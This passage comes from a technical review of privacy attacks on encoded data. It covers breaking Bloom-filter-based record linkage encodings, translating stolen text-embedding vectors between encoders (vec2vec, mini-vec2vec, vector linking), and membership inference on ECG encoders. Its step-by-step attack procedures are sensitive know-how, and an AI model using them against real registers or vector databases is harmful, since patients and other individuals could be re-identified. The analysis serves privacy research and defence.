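Graph matching was harder to stop. On 10,000 records with full overlap, salting with the year of birth lowered its F1 only from 97% to 92%. A salt that combined the birth year with letters from both names was almost unique to each person and lowered F1 to below 0.5%. But a salt works only if both databases record it identically, and this one agreed for just 70% of the true pairs, compared with 95% for the year of birth, so an owner who used it would lose many genuine matches. The experiments also support the argument about overlap, because even without a salt, F1 was at most about 4% when the databases overlapped by 83% to 93%.

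The German Research Foundation's summary of the project behind this work, *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, reports that German cancer registries rely on a method that protects less against very simple attacks than earlier studies had indicated.

### Breaking BAD

Armknecht also co-wrote the 2022 reply, which held that graph matching should not deter anyone from using privacy-preserving linkage. In *Breaking BAD?*, he and Schäfer are more pessimistic. They cite their 2024 re-test of graph matching attacks, done with Heng, and conclude that only one of the standard encodings had withstood the attacks.

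That encoding is the Bloom filter with added diffusion, or BAD. Each bit of the final code depends on up to t bits of an ordinary Bloom filter, and is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. A small difference between two names therefore spreads over many bits. Very similar records still get similar codes, but the codes of less similar records look unrelated, so the usual attack has few similarities to compare.

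Armknecht and Schäfer found a different pattern to exploit. In the names Anna Weber, Anna Koch, Paul Weber and Paul Koch, every bigram occurs in exactly two of the four names. If the attacker combines the four codes position by position, writing 1 where an odd number of codes have a 1, the bigrams mostly cancel and the result is mostly zeros. Some 1s can remain, because when two bigrams of the same name set the same Bloom filter bit, that bit is still just a 1. Diffusion doesn't prevent the cancellation, since it combines bits by the same odd-or-even rule.

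The attacker searches for groups of codes that nearly cancel and for groups of plain-text names whose bigrams nearly cancel. The attacker links the members of each group to form one network of codes and one of names, then computes node2vec vectors for both networks, rotates one set of vectors to line up with the other, and pairs the closest vectors.

With 10 hash functions and t = 10, the settings recommended for BAD, the new attack identified 905 of 1,000 people, while ordinary graph matching identified 2. With other settings, the new attack identified up to 91.6%. But Armknecht and Schäfer built the test population to suit the attack, using 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities so that many groups would cancel. They could not use the standard test sets, including the Titanic and Eurostat data, because these lack the necessary groups. The experiment shows that BAD leaks this structure,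 but not that the attack would identify most people in a real register. A register that covers many families with the same surnames and addresses might contain more such groups.

### Newer encodings

As a replacement, Armknecht and Schäfer propose an encoding called SAUL. For every possible bigram, the database holders generate four random strings of bits from a shared secret. To encode a record, they take the first string of each of its bigrams and write down the majority bit at each position. They do the same with the second, third and fourth strings, and combine the four results by the odd-or-even rule. For records of equal length with a Dice similarity of s, the probability that two codes agree at a given position is

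1/2 + 1/2 × ((2/π) arcsin s)⁴

Similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 give agreement of 56.1%, 50.07% and 50.01%. Unrelated codes agree at 50% of positions on average, and with 1,024 bits, chance typically moves this figure by about 1.6 percentage points. In the example with three surnames, the linkage unit could still see that codes 1 and 2 are alike, but it couldn't tell which is closer to code 3, so it would no longer know which one is Petersen.

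Neither the new attack nor ordinary graph matching did better than guessing against SAUL with these settings. When linking Eurostat records that contained errors, SAUL reached an F1 of 97.7%, compared with 96.4% for BAD and 99% for plain Bloom filters, and encoding took only about 10% longer than with BAD. But Armknecht and Schäfer have no proof that SAUL is secure, and BAD had also withstood the known attacks until someone designed one for it.

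In *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage*, Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge (2025) encode records using learned embeddings. They use word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, to give each bigram a vector of 300 numbers, then convert it into a string of bits with at most 15 ones. A record's code has a 1 wherever any of its bigrams' strings has a 1, as in a Bloom filter. They appear to have trained word2vec on an alphabetical list of all possible bigrams instead of on real names. If so, the vectors reflect which bigrams are close together in that list, and it is unclear what advantage the learning brings.

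Vaiwsri and Ranbaduge ran the 2020 graph matching attack on voter records and on titles of computer science papers, giving the attacker the same data and settings as the owner. On every data set, the attack identified fewer records with the new encoding than with Bloom filters or tabulation min-hashing. Compared with two-step hashing, the new encoding was safer for short records, such as names, but less safe for long ones. It also made more linkage errors on long records. When the code contained a voter's names, street and city, and the linkage unit accepted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8, 57% of the accepted pairs were true matches, compared with 95% for Bloom filters. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the new encoding's share to 98%.

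## Translating vectors from an unknown model

Graph matching identified people from their encoded records only when the attacker's list covered almost the same population. With learned embeddings, an attacker may not need any records in common with the target. Suppose an intruder copies the vector database of a company that uses a private encoder. The intruder can't query the encoder, doesn't know its design and has none of the texts, so the inversion methods described earlier don't work.

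The attacker can still run freely available encoders on public text, but can't meaningfully compare the results with the stolen vectors, because each encoder has its own coordinates. If the attacker could translate each stolen vector into the one a known encoder would have produced for the same text, the usual attacks would work again. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, the first method to learn such a translation for text embeddings without any examples of the same text encoded by both models. The attacker only has to know that the vectors encode text and which language the text is in. Unlike vec2text, vec2vec outputs another vector, which the attacker still has to interpret.

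### How vec2vec learns to translate

vec2vec connects the two encoders' spaces through a third, shared space. Each encoder gets two small networks called adapters, one leading into the shared space and one leading out of it. A further network, T, works inside the shared space. The translation of a stolen vector u is

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

where A₁ is the adapter from the unknown encoder's space and B₂ is the adapter into the known encoder's space. F₂ translates in the opposite direction.

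If the attacker had pairs, training could simply push each translation towards the right answer. The attacker has only two piles of vectors from different texts, so the training uses four indirect requirements:

- **Plausibility.** Networks called discriminators try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators try to tell which encoder a vector in the shared space came from.
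- **Reconstruction.** A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own space should come back unchanged, so training reduces ‖B₁(T(A₁(u))) − u‖².
- **Round trip.** A vector translated into the other space and back should also come back unchanged, so training reduces ‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖².
- **Pairwise similarity.** Two vectors should be as similar after translation as before, so training reduces (uᵢ · uⱼ − F₁(uᵢ) · F₁(uⱼ))².

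Plausibility alone would allow a translator to turn notes about diabetes into vectors about ferries and the reverse, since the collection as a whole would still look genuine. The round trip doesn't rule this out either, because the translator could undo the swap on the way back. Pairwise similarity does, because the diabetes notes would no longer be close to the notes about insulin. (The formula printed in the paper compares pairs of texts from one pile with unrelated pairs from the other. Comparing each pair with its own translation, as here, appears to be what it means.)

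For one pair of encoders, vec2vec's translations matched the right text 91% of the time. Without the round-trip requirement, the pairwise requirement or the discriminators in the shared space, the translations almost never matched the right text.

### How accurate the translations are

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on all 20 source-target pairs of five text encoders. For each pair, they trained it on a million vectors from each encoder. The texts came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia, and no text went to both encoders. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same text. A real attacker wouldn't have those genuine vectors, so the test measures how precise the translation is, not what the attacker learns.

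Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, start from the same language model, BERT. Their coordinates are still so similar that a vector from one can often be matched to its counterpart in another without translation. The table therefore separates the six combinations of these encoders from the other 14, in which almost no untranslated vectors could be matched.

| Test texts | Different base models, translated | Both based on BERT, translated | Both based on BERT, untranslated |
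|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| 800 tweets | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| 8,192 medical records | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The perfect scores on medical records all come from GTE and Stella, where the attacker could have skipped the translation. For other BERT-based combinations, translating the records made matching worse. Translating from GTE to E5, for instance, reduced the share of correct matches from 98% to 54%.

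Between encoders with different base models, half of the combinations matched 12% of the medical records or fewer. Random guessing would match only about 0.01%. Even in one of the worst combinations, which matched 1% of records, the right record still ranked 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing.

vec2vec also had trouble with CLIP, the encoder trained on images and captions. Translations into its space found the right match for between 0% and 35% of texts, and translations out of it for between 0% and 72%. It did better with Qwen, a text encoder with 4 billion parameters, many times more than the others. Translations between Qwen and GTE found the right match among 1,024 candidates about 90% of the time, after 20 days of training on one graphics processor.

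### What an attacker learns from them

To infer diagnoses, Jha and colleagues encoded 2,673 disease descriptions with the known encoder and listed the ten closest to each medical record's translated vector. When the two encoders had different base models, the ten included at least one correct diagnosis for 9% to 36% of the records. Untranslated vectors scored 3% to 20%, which is roughly the success rate of ten random guesses, because their coordinates are not meaningful in the known encoder's space. Vectors that the known encoder produced directly from the records scored 76% to 100%. Translation therefore preserved some of the medical content but lost most of it.

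They also reconstructed text from the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails, using ZSinvert, an inversion method that needs no training for a new encoder. GPT-4o compared each reconstruction with the original and answered yes or no to whether it leaked any information. For the best combination of encoders, it answered yes for 80% of the emails. The reconstruction of an email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was a garbled sentence about emails discussing an employee complaint to the public, with the company's name written as "NROn".

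The 80% figure is the highest of many combinations on a small sample, so a typical result would be lower. The criterion is also as weak as the one in the earlier test of ZSinvert on Enron emails. Asking GPT-4o to judge reconstructions of the wrong emails would show how many of its positive answers were due to chance.

### How many vectors the attacker needs

An intruder can encode as much public text as they like but can't increase the number of stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues tested the effect of reducing only the number of vectors from the unknown encoder. Translations from GTE to GTR, another text encoder, found the right match for 1% of texts with 10,000 vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million.

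Training also fails often. When training was started from 15 different random settings, 14 translators between two BERT-based encoders reached 80% accuracy within a fixed amount of training, but only three between unrelated encoders did. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts, but an attacker can't choose the best one this way because measuring accuracy requires the true matches.

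*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) averaged over all attempts instead. It measured error as the share of candidates closer to the translation than the right one, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for guessing. Across ten encoder pairs, tested on texts from Natural Questions, vec2vec's average error was 0.41.

### When the two collections differ

In the test on medical records, Jha and colleagues trained the translator on Wikipedia passages encoded with the unknown encoder, then applied it to the records. Someone who steals a hospital's database would normally have only vectors of medical records from that encoder. They would have to train the translator on those vectors and on public texts of their own choosing, which might cover quite different subjects.

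vec2vec's discriminators could then mislead the translator. They reward it for making the stolen collection as a whole look like the attacker's. Suppose nine in ten stolen vectors describe patients, while only one in twenty of the attacker's texts is medical. A faithful translation would put far too many vectors in the medical region, and the discriminators would recognise them as translations. The translator could fool them better by spreading the patients' notes over sport, history and other subjects. The pairwise requirement works against this, but Jha and colleagues did not test which would win.

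An attacker who guesses that the vectors come from a hospital can collect public medical texts, which are more likely to resemble the texts behind the vectors. The attacker may also get suitable vectors if the database's owner ran its private encoder on public material, such as its own website, and stored the results in the same database.

### mini-vec2vec

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adapters and discriminators with a single rotation. If two encoders assign the same similarity to any two texts, their vectors form the same shape, and the attacker only has to rotate one shape until it fits the other. The owner could not stop this attack by applying a secret rotation to the vectors, because that leaves their shape unchanged.

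The attacker first subtracts the average vector from each collection and scales every vector to length 1. The attack then has five steps.

**1. Clustering.** The attacker groups the stolen vectors into 20 clusters by similarity, does the same with their own vectors, and calculates the centre of each cluster. The clusters should correspond to recurring subjects, so both collections should contain similar clusters even though they share no texts.

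**2. Match the clusters.** The attacker calculates how similar the centres within each collection are to one another, then looks for the matching π that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. It maximises

Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) × Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

where Sᴬ holds the similarities between the stolen clusters and Sᴮ those between the attacker's. In an example with three clusters, suppose stolen clusters 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.6, clusters 1 and 3 have 0.1, and clusters 2 and 3 have −0.2. The attacker's own clusters concern nutrition, cooking and football. Nutrition and cooking have a similarity of 0.5, nutrition and football 0.2, and cooking and football −0.1.

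Matching cluster 1 to nutrition, cluster 2 to cooking and cluster 3 to football gives a score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.34, counting each pair once. Swapping nutrition and cooking gives 0.25, and the other four matchings also score less than 0.34. The attacker has now labelled the stolen clusters without reading any of the stolen texts. With 20 clusters there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings, too many to try, so the attacker starts from a random one and swaps clusters as long as the score rises. The attacker repeats this search 30 times and keeps the highest-scoring matching.

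**3. Describe every vector by its distance from the landmarks.** The matched centres serve as anchors. The attacker replaces each vector x with the list

r(x) = [cos(x, c₁), cos(x, c₂), …, cos(x, c₂₀)]

where the c's are the centres in that vector's own space, in matched order. This list is called a relative representation. Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 for anchors whose pairing is known. The coordinates of x mean nothing outside its own space, but its similarities to shared landmarks should be about the same in both. A stolen vector with similarities of 0.7 to nutrition, 0.4 to cooking and 0.1 to football probably concerns something like diet, and the attacker's texts with similar lists probably do too.

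Some clusters will be matched incorrectly, so the attacker repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and joins the results into lists of 600 numbers, which makes errors in a few runs matter less.

**4. Fit a rotation.** The attacker pairs each stolen vector with the average of the 50 vectors of their own that have the most similar lists. An average works better than a single vector because the attacker's collection has no exact counterpart. Let X hold the stolen vectors as rows and Y their approximate partners. The attacker looks for the rotation W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖². Since a rotation doesn't change lengths, this means making the rows of XW point as nearly as possible in the same directions as those of Y. A standard decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Σ only stretches, and the best choice is

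W = UVᵀ

**5. Refinement.** The attacker rotates 10,000 stolen vectors with W, pairs each with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the known space, and fits a new rotation to these better pairs. The attacker then replaces W with the average of the old and new rotations. After 50 to 100 rounds, the attacker groups the stolen vectors into 500 clusters, rotates the cluster centres with W, and uses the rotated centres as starting points for clustering their own vectors. The attacker then fits W one last time to the resulting pairs of centres.

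The first rotation is poor. When vectors from the Granite encoder were rotated into GTR's space, their average cosine similarity with the correct vectors was 0.25 after step 4 and 0.57 after step 5. That was enough to find the right match among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time, because the wrong candidates were much less similar.

Mini-vec2vec matched 96% to 100% of texts from Natural Questions across the same 20 combinations of encoders that Jha and colleagues used. It used about 26,000 vectors from each encoder and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. Its results hardly varied between runs. Schnaus and colleagues measured an average error of 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec in the test where vec2vec's was 0.41. vec2vec's failures with small collections and unlucky starts are therefore weak evidence that the vectors are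 safe.

### Tests with different collections

mini-vec2vec also assumes that both collections have the same mix of subjects, and Dar took both from Natural Questions. If the attacker's texts include no cluster on cardiology, step 2 will match the stolen cardiology cluster to something else.

Schnaus and colleagues ran the closest test of this problem by adapting the method to match images with captions. Their version, GeoWarP, uses a stronger search to match the clusters, then alternates between pairing individual vectors one to one and refitting the rotation. When the photographs and captions came from the same dataset, but the training data contained no photograph's own caption, the average error was 0.154. When the captions came from another dataset, the error was 0.236, and most of the increase came from one way of computing the caption vectors. The method therefore still worked across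 collections, but both datasets describe photographs, so they differ much less than hospital records and Wikipedia do.

Brain scans provide another test without shared examples. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, trained a separate encoder for each of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner. They aligned the people's embeddings with mini-vec2vec, using photographs that only one of them had seen. They then took one person's rotated embedding of a new photograph and found the closest of another person's 515 embeddings. The closest embedding was of the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The photographs all came from one collection, so this test also leaves open the question about mismatched subject matter.

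To choose among unreliable runs, they made ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and kept those that agreed with one another, so that going from person A to B and then to C gave nearly the same result as going straight from A to C. This might help an attacker, who could translate stolen vectors into the spaces of several known encoders and check the translations against each other in the same way, without knowing any true matches.

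### Vector linking

Sometimes an attacker knows a few pairs, for example because the stolen database kept the file names of some public documents. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 to 30 such pairs to find all the other documents that two databases have in common. The paper presents this as a way to merge databases, but an intruder could also use it to learn which documents from the intruder's own collection a company holds.

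Their method relies on short distances. They encoded the same texts with two encoders, grouped pairs of texts by their distance in one space, and measured how well the distances in the two spaces correlated within each group. The correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs in one collection and fell to about zero for distant pairs.

A simplified model of training explains why short distances agree. Many encoders learn by pulling two versions of the same text together while spreading the vectors out as a whole. In one dimension, let g be the square of the factor by which an encoder stretches small distances. Pulling versions together favours a small g and spreading favours a large one, and training minimises

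c·g − (λ/2) log g

where c depends on how much the versions differ and λ is the weight on spreading. The minimum is at g = λ/(2c). Two encoders with the same c but different weights therefore stretch small distances by √(λ₁/2c) and √(λ₂/2c). The ratio between them is √(λ₁/λ₂) for every close pair, so their short distances agree up to a constant factor. Chen and colleagues prove a version for many dimensions, assuming that the versions of a text vary equally in all directions. The result doesn't apply to long distances.

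The linking works in rounds:

1. Choose several small sets of known pairs as anchors, with the anchors in each set spread widely.
2. For each set, describe every vector v by the numbers e^(−d/σ), where d is its distance to each anchor and σ sets the scale. A distant anchor contributes a number close to zero, so its unreliable distance has little influence.
3. Propose a link between two vectors if each has the other as its closest match.
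4. Count how many sets of anchors led to each link. If n of N sets did, the link's confidence is (1 + n)/(2 + N). A link with 45 votes out of 48 gets 0.92, and one with 2 votes gets 0.06.
5. Add the links with high confidence to the known pairs, and start again.

In the main test, 30% of distinct documents were in both databases. With 15 known pairs, the method found 80% to 96% of the shared documents, depending on the collection and the encoders, which included commercial ones from OpenAI and Mistral. About 80% of its links were correct. On a collection of 5.4 million documents, with 30 known pairs, it found 69% of the shared documents, and 94% of its links were correct. That calculation took less than an hour.

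These databases overlapped by 46% on the measure used for personal records, about half of what graph matching needed, but graph matching had no known pairs to start from. The first 15 pairs matter mainly as a seed for the repeated rounds. When Chen and colleagues turned off those rounds in one test, F1 fell from 70.5% to 1.9%.

Vector linking could turn 15 pairs into thousands. It doesn't reveal what the unshared documents contain, but the attacker could use the pairs to fit a translation for the rest of the database. ALGEN, which aligns two spaces from known pairs, would be one way to do this.

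Chen and colleagues conclude that a single translation for the whole space is unreliable, which seems to contradict mini-vec2vec's results. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for linking, because each correlation covers only pairs at about the same distance. If all the pairs in a group have distances between 1.30 and 1.32, there is hardly any variation to correlate, even if both encoders agree that the texts are unrelated. A low correlation within the group of distant pairs is therefore compatible with good agreement overall.

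Chen and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to the 15 known pairs, and it found at most 12% of the shared documents. But a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers, and 15 pairs determine only a small fraction of them. mini-vec2vec, which they did not include in their comparison, fits its rotation to tens of thousands of approximate pairs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

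In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on the same statistical picture of reality. This would explain why encoders with different designs and training data arrange texts alike. They called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances. Jha and colleagues made the stronger claim that the shared structure is regular enough for an attacker to learn a translation without pairs.

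*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the hypothesis holds for one kind of idealised model, which learns to give similar vectors to paired inputs. If their pairs relate the same states of the world, separately trained models learn the same embedding up to a rotation. Otherwise, the difference between the pairs limits how far the embeddings can diverge. For example, a hospital encoder trained to bring together notes by the same doctor could arrange notes differently from an encoder trained to bring together notes on the same disease.

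### Whether the agreement is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the evidence for convergence is an artefact of measurement. A common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities in one space with those in another. With limited samples, CKA is above zero even for unrelated vectors, and it rises with their number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favours models with many layers. Large models can therefore look more alike just because of their size.

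To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's vectors so that they no longer belong to the same inputs, and repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles they take the score τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

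They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 images with their texts. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after it, and they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. Another measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, still had a correlation with ability of about 0.85 after calibration. As ability rose, the models' nearest neighbours matched more closely, but the distances between items did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they name after Aristotle, that models converge only on which items are near each other.

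You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, they connect all items into the network with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then count how many connections two models' trees share. After calibration, this measure also showed clear agreement for all 204 pairs of models, and the agreement generally grew with model size.

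They then gave each shared connection less weight if the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = e^(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and τ now sets how much disagreement the test tolerates. With τ = 0.1, a connection that is 10% longer in one model keeps 39% of its weight. At that setting, 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained, compared with about 6% of each at τ = 0.01. A stricter test inevitably lowers agreement, but the growth in agreement with model size also faded. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

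The global measure also partly reflects local structure because it is based on a minimum spanning tree. Such a tree always connects each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its connections are between nearest neighbours. This may partly explain why the global and local measures were so closely correlated (0.97) across the pairs of models.

### What each view predicts for the attack

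If the original hypothesis is right, one rotation should translate between any two capable encoders, and the attack should get easier as encoders improve. mini-vec2vec's results fit the first prediction but don't test the second, because its five encoders are all small and were not chosen to differ in ability. The critics' evidence comes from comparing image or video models with language models, so two text encoders may still share much more than neighbours.

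If Gröger and colleagues are right and their finding extends to text encoders, a rotation would fit many distances poorly. An attacker would then do better to work outwards from nearby anchors, as in vector linking. Matching 20 clusters by their similarities would be the weakest step, because it relies on long distances.

With images and captions, by contrast, Schnaus and colleagues found that large clusters agreed more consistently between models than small neighbourhoods did. Similarly, GeoWarP usually placed a photograph near captions of the same kind of scene but couldn't identify the correct caption. About 15% of all captions were closer to the photograph than the correct one (an error of 0.154), compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

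Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as local. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, note that the neighbour measure depends on the number of samples. Among 1,024 varied images, the ten nearest neighbours of a beach photograph may be other outdoor scenes. Among a million, they might all be beaches at sunset, and two models could easily disagree about which ten are closest. Agreement on neighbours in a small sample may therefore amount to agreement on clusters in a large one. Agreement on clusters would be enough to reveal a document's subject to an attacker, but not its details.

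The conclusion that relations converge, even though distances don't, suggests that the attack should still work when distances differ moderately, as long as it depends mainly on which vectors are closest. The brain scans support this. The pairwise distances in two people's embeddings had an average correlation of only 0.63, yet the rotation found the right photograph 78% of the time.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish between models that share neighbourhoods and models that share coordinates. An attacker can learn a translation only if the models share neighbourhoods, and doesn't need one if they share coordinates, as the encoders based on BERT do. A private encoder made by further training a public model may keep coordinates close to the public ones, so an intruder should try the stolen vectors on related public encoders before attempting a translation.

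CKA predicted GeoWarP's success well, accounting for 69% of the variation in results across pairs of models from seven scientific fields. Calculating it requires vectors from both encoders for the same inputs, so an attacker can't do it, but the owner of a private encoder can, by encoding a few thousand public texts with it and with the popular public encoders. A high score would indicate that keeping the encoder secret gives little protection, though a low score wouldn't rule out a better attack.

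## Finding out whose heart recordings trained a model

An encoder can reveal information about the people it was trained on, as well as the people whose data it encodes. PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database* contains electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 15 patients at a Boston hospital. All had severe heart failure, so anyone who finds out that a person is in the database learns that person's diagnosis and hospital.

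Suppose a company trains an encoder on such recordings and lets customers submit ECGs. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's ECG submits it and uses the response to try to tell whether that person was one of the training patients. The ECG may already show heart failure, so membership reveals most when the ECG doesn't show the condition, or when the person wants to hide a hospital visit or participation in a study.

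### Contrastive learning and masked reconstruction

In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on encoders that were each trained on one of five public ECG collections. They cut the recordings into ten-second windows and trained four kinds of encoder without using diagnoses. SimCLR and TS2Vec use contrastive learning, and the other two, both masked autoencoders, use masked reconstruction.

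Contrastive learning makes two slightly altered copies of each window. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar vectors and to keep them apart from the vectors of other windows. If z is the vector of one copy and z⁺ that of its partner, the error is

−log [e^(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(z, zⱼ)/τ)]

The sum covers the partner and the copies of all other windows in the same training batch. The constant τ, here 0.2, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. With two other vectors, each with similarity 0.1 to z, the error is 0.24 when the partner's similarity is 0.5 and 0.04 when it is 0.9.

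The encoder processes each training window many times, so it may place altered copies of that window closer together than altered copies of a new one. *EncoderMI* (2021) used this effect to identify the training images of contrastive encoders. The attacker trains a separate encoder on known images, learns how its embeddings of training images differ from those of other images, and looks for the same difference in the victim's encoder.

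A masked autoencoder hides half of each window and learns to fill in the gaps. Its error is the average squared difference between the true signal and the prediction in the hidden parts. This training never compares two windows, so it doesn't directly pull their vectors together. The network may still fill gaps more accurately in windows it was trained on, in which case the error can reveal membership even if the vectors don't.

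### Scores compared with embeddings

One attacker sees only a score for each window of a recording. The score is the reconstruction error for masked autoencoders and the similarity between altered copies of the window for contrastive encoders. For each person, the attacker averages the 50 scores that most strongly suggest membership in the training data.

Another attacker sees the embeddings and already knows some of the training patients. This attacker averages each person's embeddings and measures the distance from that average to the five nearest known training patients. The attacker treats a short distance as evidence that the person was also in the training data.

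The table shows each attack's AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Training collection | SimCLR, scores | SimCLR, embeddings | Masked autoencoder, scores | Masked autoencoder, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB, long wearable recordings | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| CHFDB, the heart failure patients | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| LTDB, day-long recordings | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
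| MITDB, irregular heartbeats | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| SHAREE, high blood pressure | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The masked autoencoder in the table is a convolutional network. The other masked autoencoder, a transformer, revealed less through its embeddings, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.61. The results for TS2Vec's embeddings were close to SimCLR's, including 1.00 on BUTQDB and CHFDB.

Even when the AUC is high, an attacker may not be able to be confident about anyone. Wang and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag only 1% of non-members and counted how many members exceeded it. With contrastive embeddings, all tested members of BUTQDB and CHFDB exceeded it, but only 26% to 28% of those in SHAREE did. With the transformer's embeddings, the share was 6% for SHAREE and zero for LTDB.

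Withholding embeddings doesn't always protect privacy. On BUTQDB, the convolutional autoencoder's reconstruction errors exposed 67% of members, while its embeddings exposed 57%. Training a small network to combine several statistics of the scores improved the attack in some cases and weakened it in others.

These percentages come from very few people. The attack identified 100%, 43% and 14% of members from CHFDB embeddings, which match seven, three and one out of seven and suggest that the test included seven members. The BUTQDB figures also fit seven members, the LTDB figures fit three, and the SHAREE figures fit 69. An attack that detects two thirds of members on average would still find all seven about 6% of the time.

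The study also had too few people to establish a false positive rate of 1%. It used as many non-members as members, and had to divide them between setting the threshold and testing it. If the threshold is just above the highest score among eight non-members, a ninth will exceed it 11% of the time on average. The study reports each attack's advantage, which is the share of members detected minus the false positive rate. For every attack that detected anyone, it subtracts exactly 1%, which is apparently the intended rate rather than a measured one.

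### The person or the dataset

In each test, all the members came from the collection used to train the encoder, and the non-members came from other collections. Wang and colleagues chose this design because hospitals may train on nearly all their patients, leaving few for comparison. But this design lets an attack succeed by recognising the collection instead of the person.

The collections differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. The patients have different illnesses, and the recordings were made differently. According to PhysioNet, the heart failure recordings typically cover frequencies from about 0.1 to 40 hertz. The BUTQDB device took 1,000 measurements a second, while the SHAREE device took 128. Wang and colleagues converted all recordings to 250 measurements a second, used one channel and standardised the amplitude. These steps can't restore frequencies that a device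 didn't record, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may leave traces.

The embedding attack is especially open to this objection because it measures how close a person is to other members. Contrastive training pulls copies of the same window together, but it pushes windows from different members apart. The members of CHFDB do, however, clearly share a hospital, a type of recorder and a disease.

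Training might also change all members' vectors in a similar way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* that the length of an image's vector can help show whether the image was in a contrastive encoder's training data. The ECG results don't show whether training had a similar effect on the ECG vectors.

Wang and colleagues write that drawing non-members from several collections removes trivial dataset cues. It can't remove them all, since a classifier that only recognised CHFDB recordings would still classify everyone correctly. Elsewhere they accept that their results may confuse the person with the dataset, and argue that revealing which hospital contributed data is itself a leak. That is a reasonable concern for the hospital, but it doesn't show that a particular patient took part. The attack might also flag a patient whom the same hospital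 recorded on the same device but left out of the training data, or miss a member whose ECG came from a smartwatch.

The same flaw has affected research on other models. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat the best reported attack on each of eight published test sets without using the model. In one set, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members were about events after 2022. A classifier using only the words identified 94.7% of members with 5% false positives, while the best attack on a model identified 43.2%.

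An auditor could run the same check on ECGs by training a classifier on the raw recordings, or by repeating the embedding attack on an untrained encoder. If either reached an AUC of 1.00 on CHFDB, the original attack's perfect score would not be evidence of a leak from training. Wang and colleagues report neither check.

A blind test can also miss real differences between members and non-members. *FiMMIA* (2025) found the image collection LAION-MI mostly free of such differences, but Das and colleagues had separated some of its members from non-members by their captions. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can measure how well an attack works without non-members drawn from the same source as the members.

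### Tests on patients from the same source

Two studies of health-record models meet this condition by comparing training patients with others from the same hospital database, MIMIC-IV. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) scored 10,000 records by the probability the model assigned to their least expected entries. Training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

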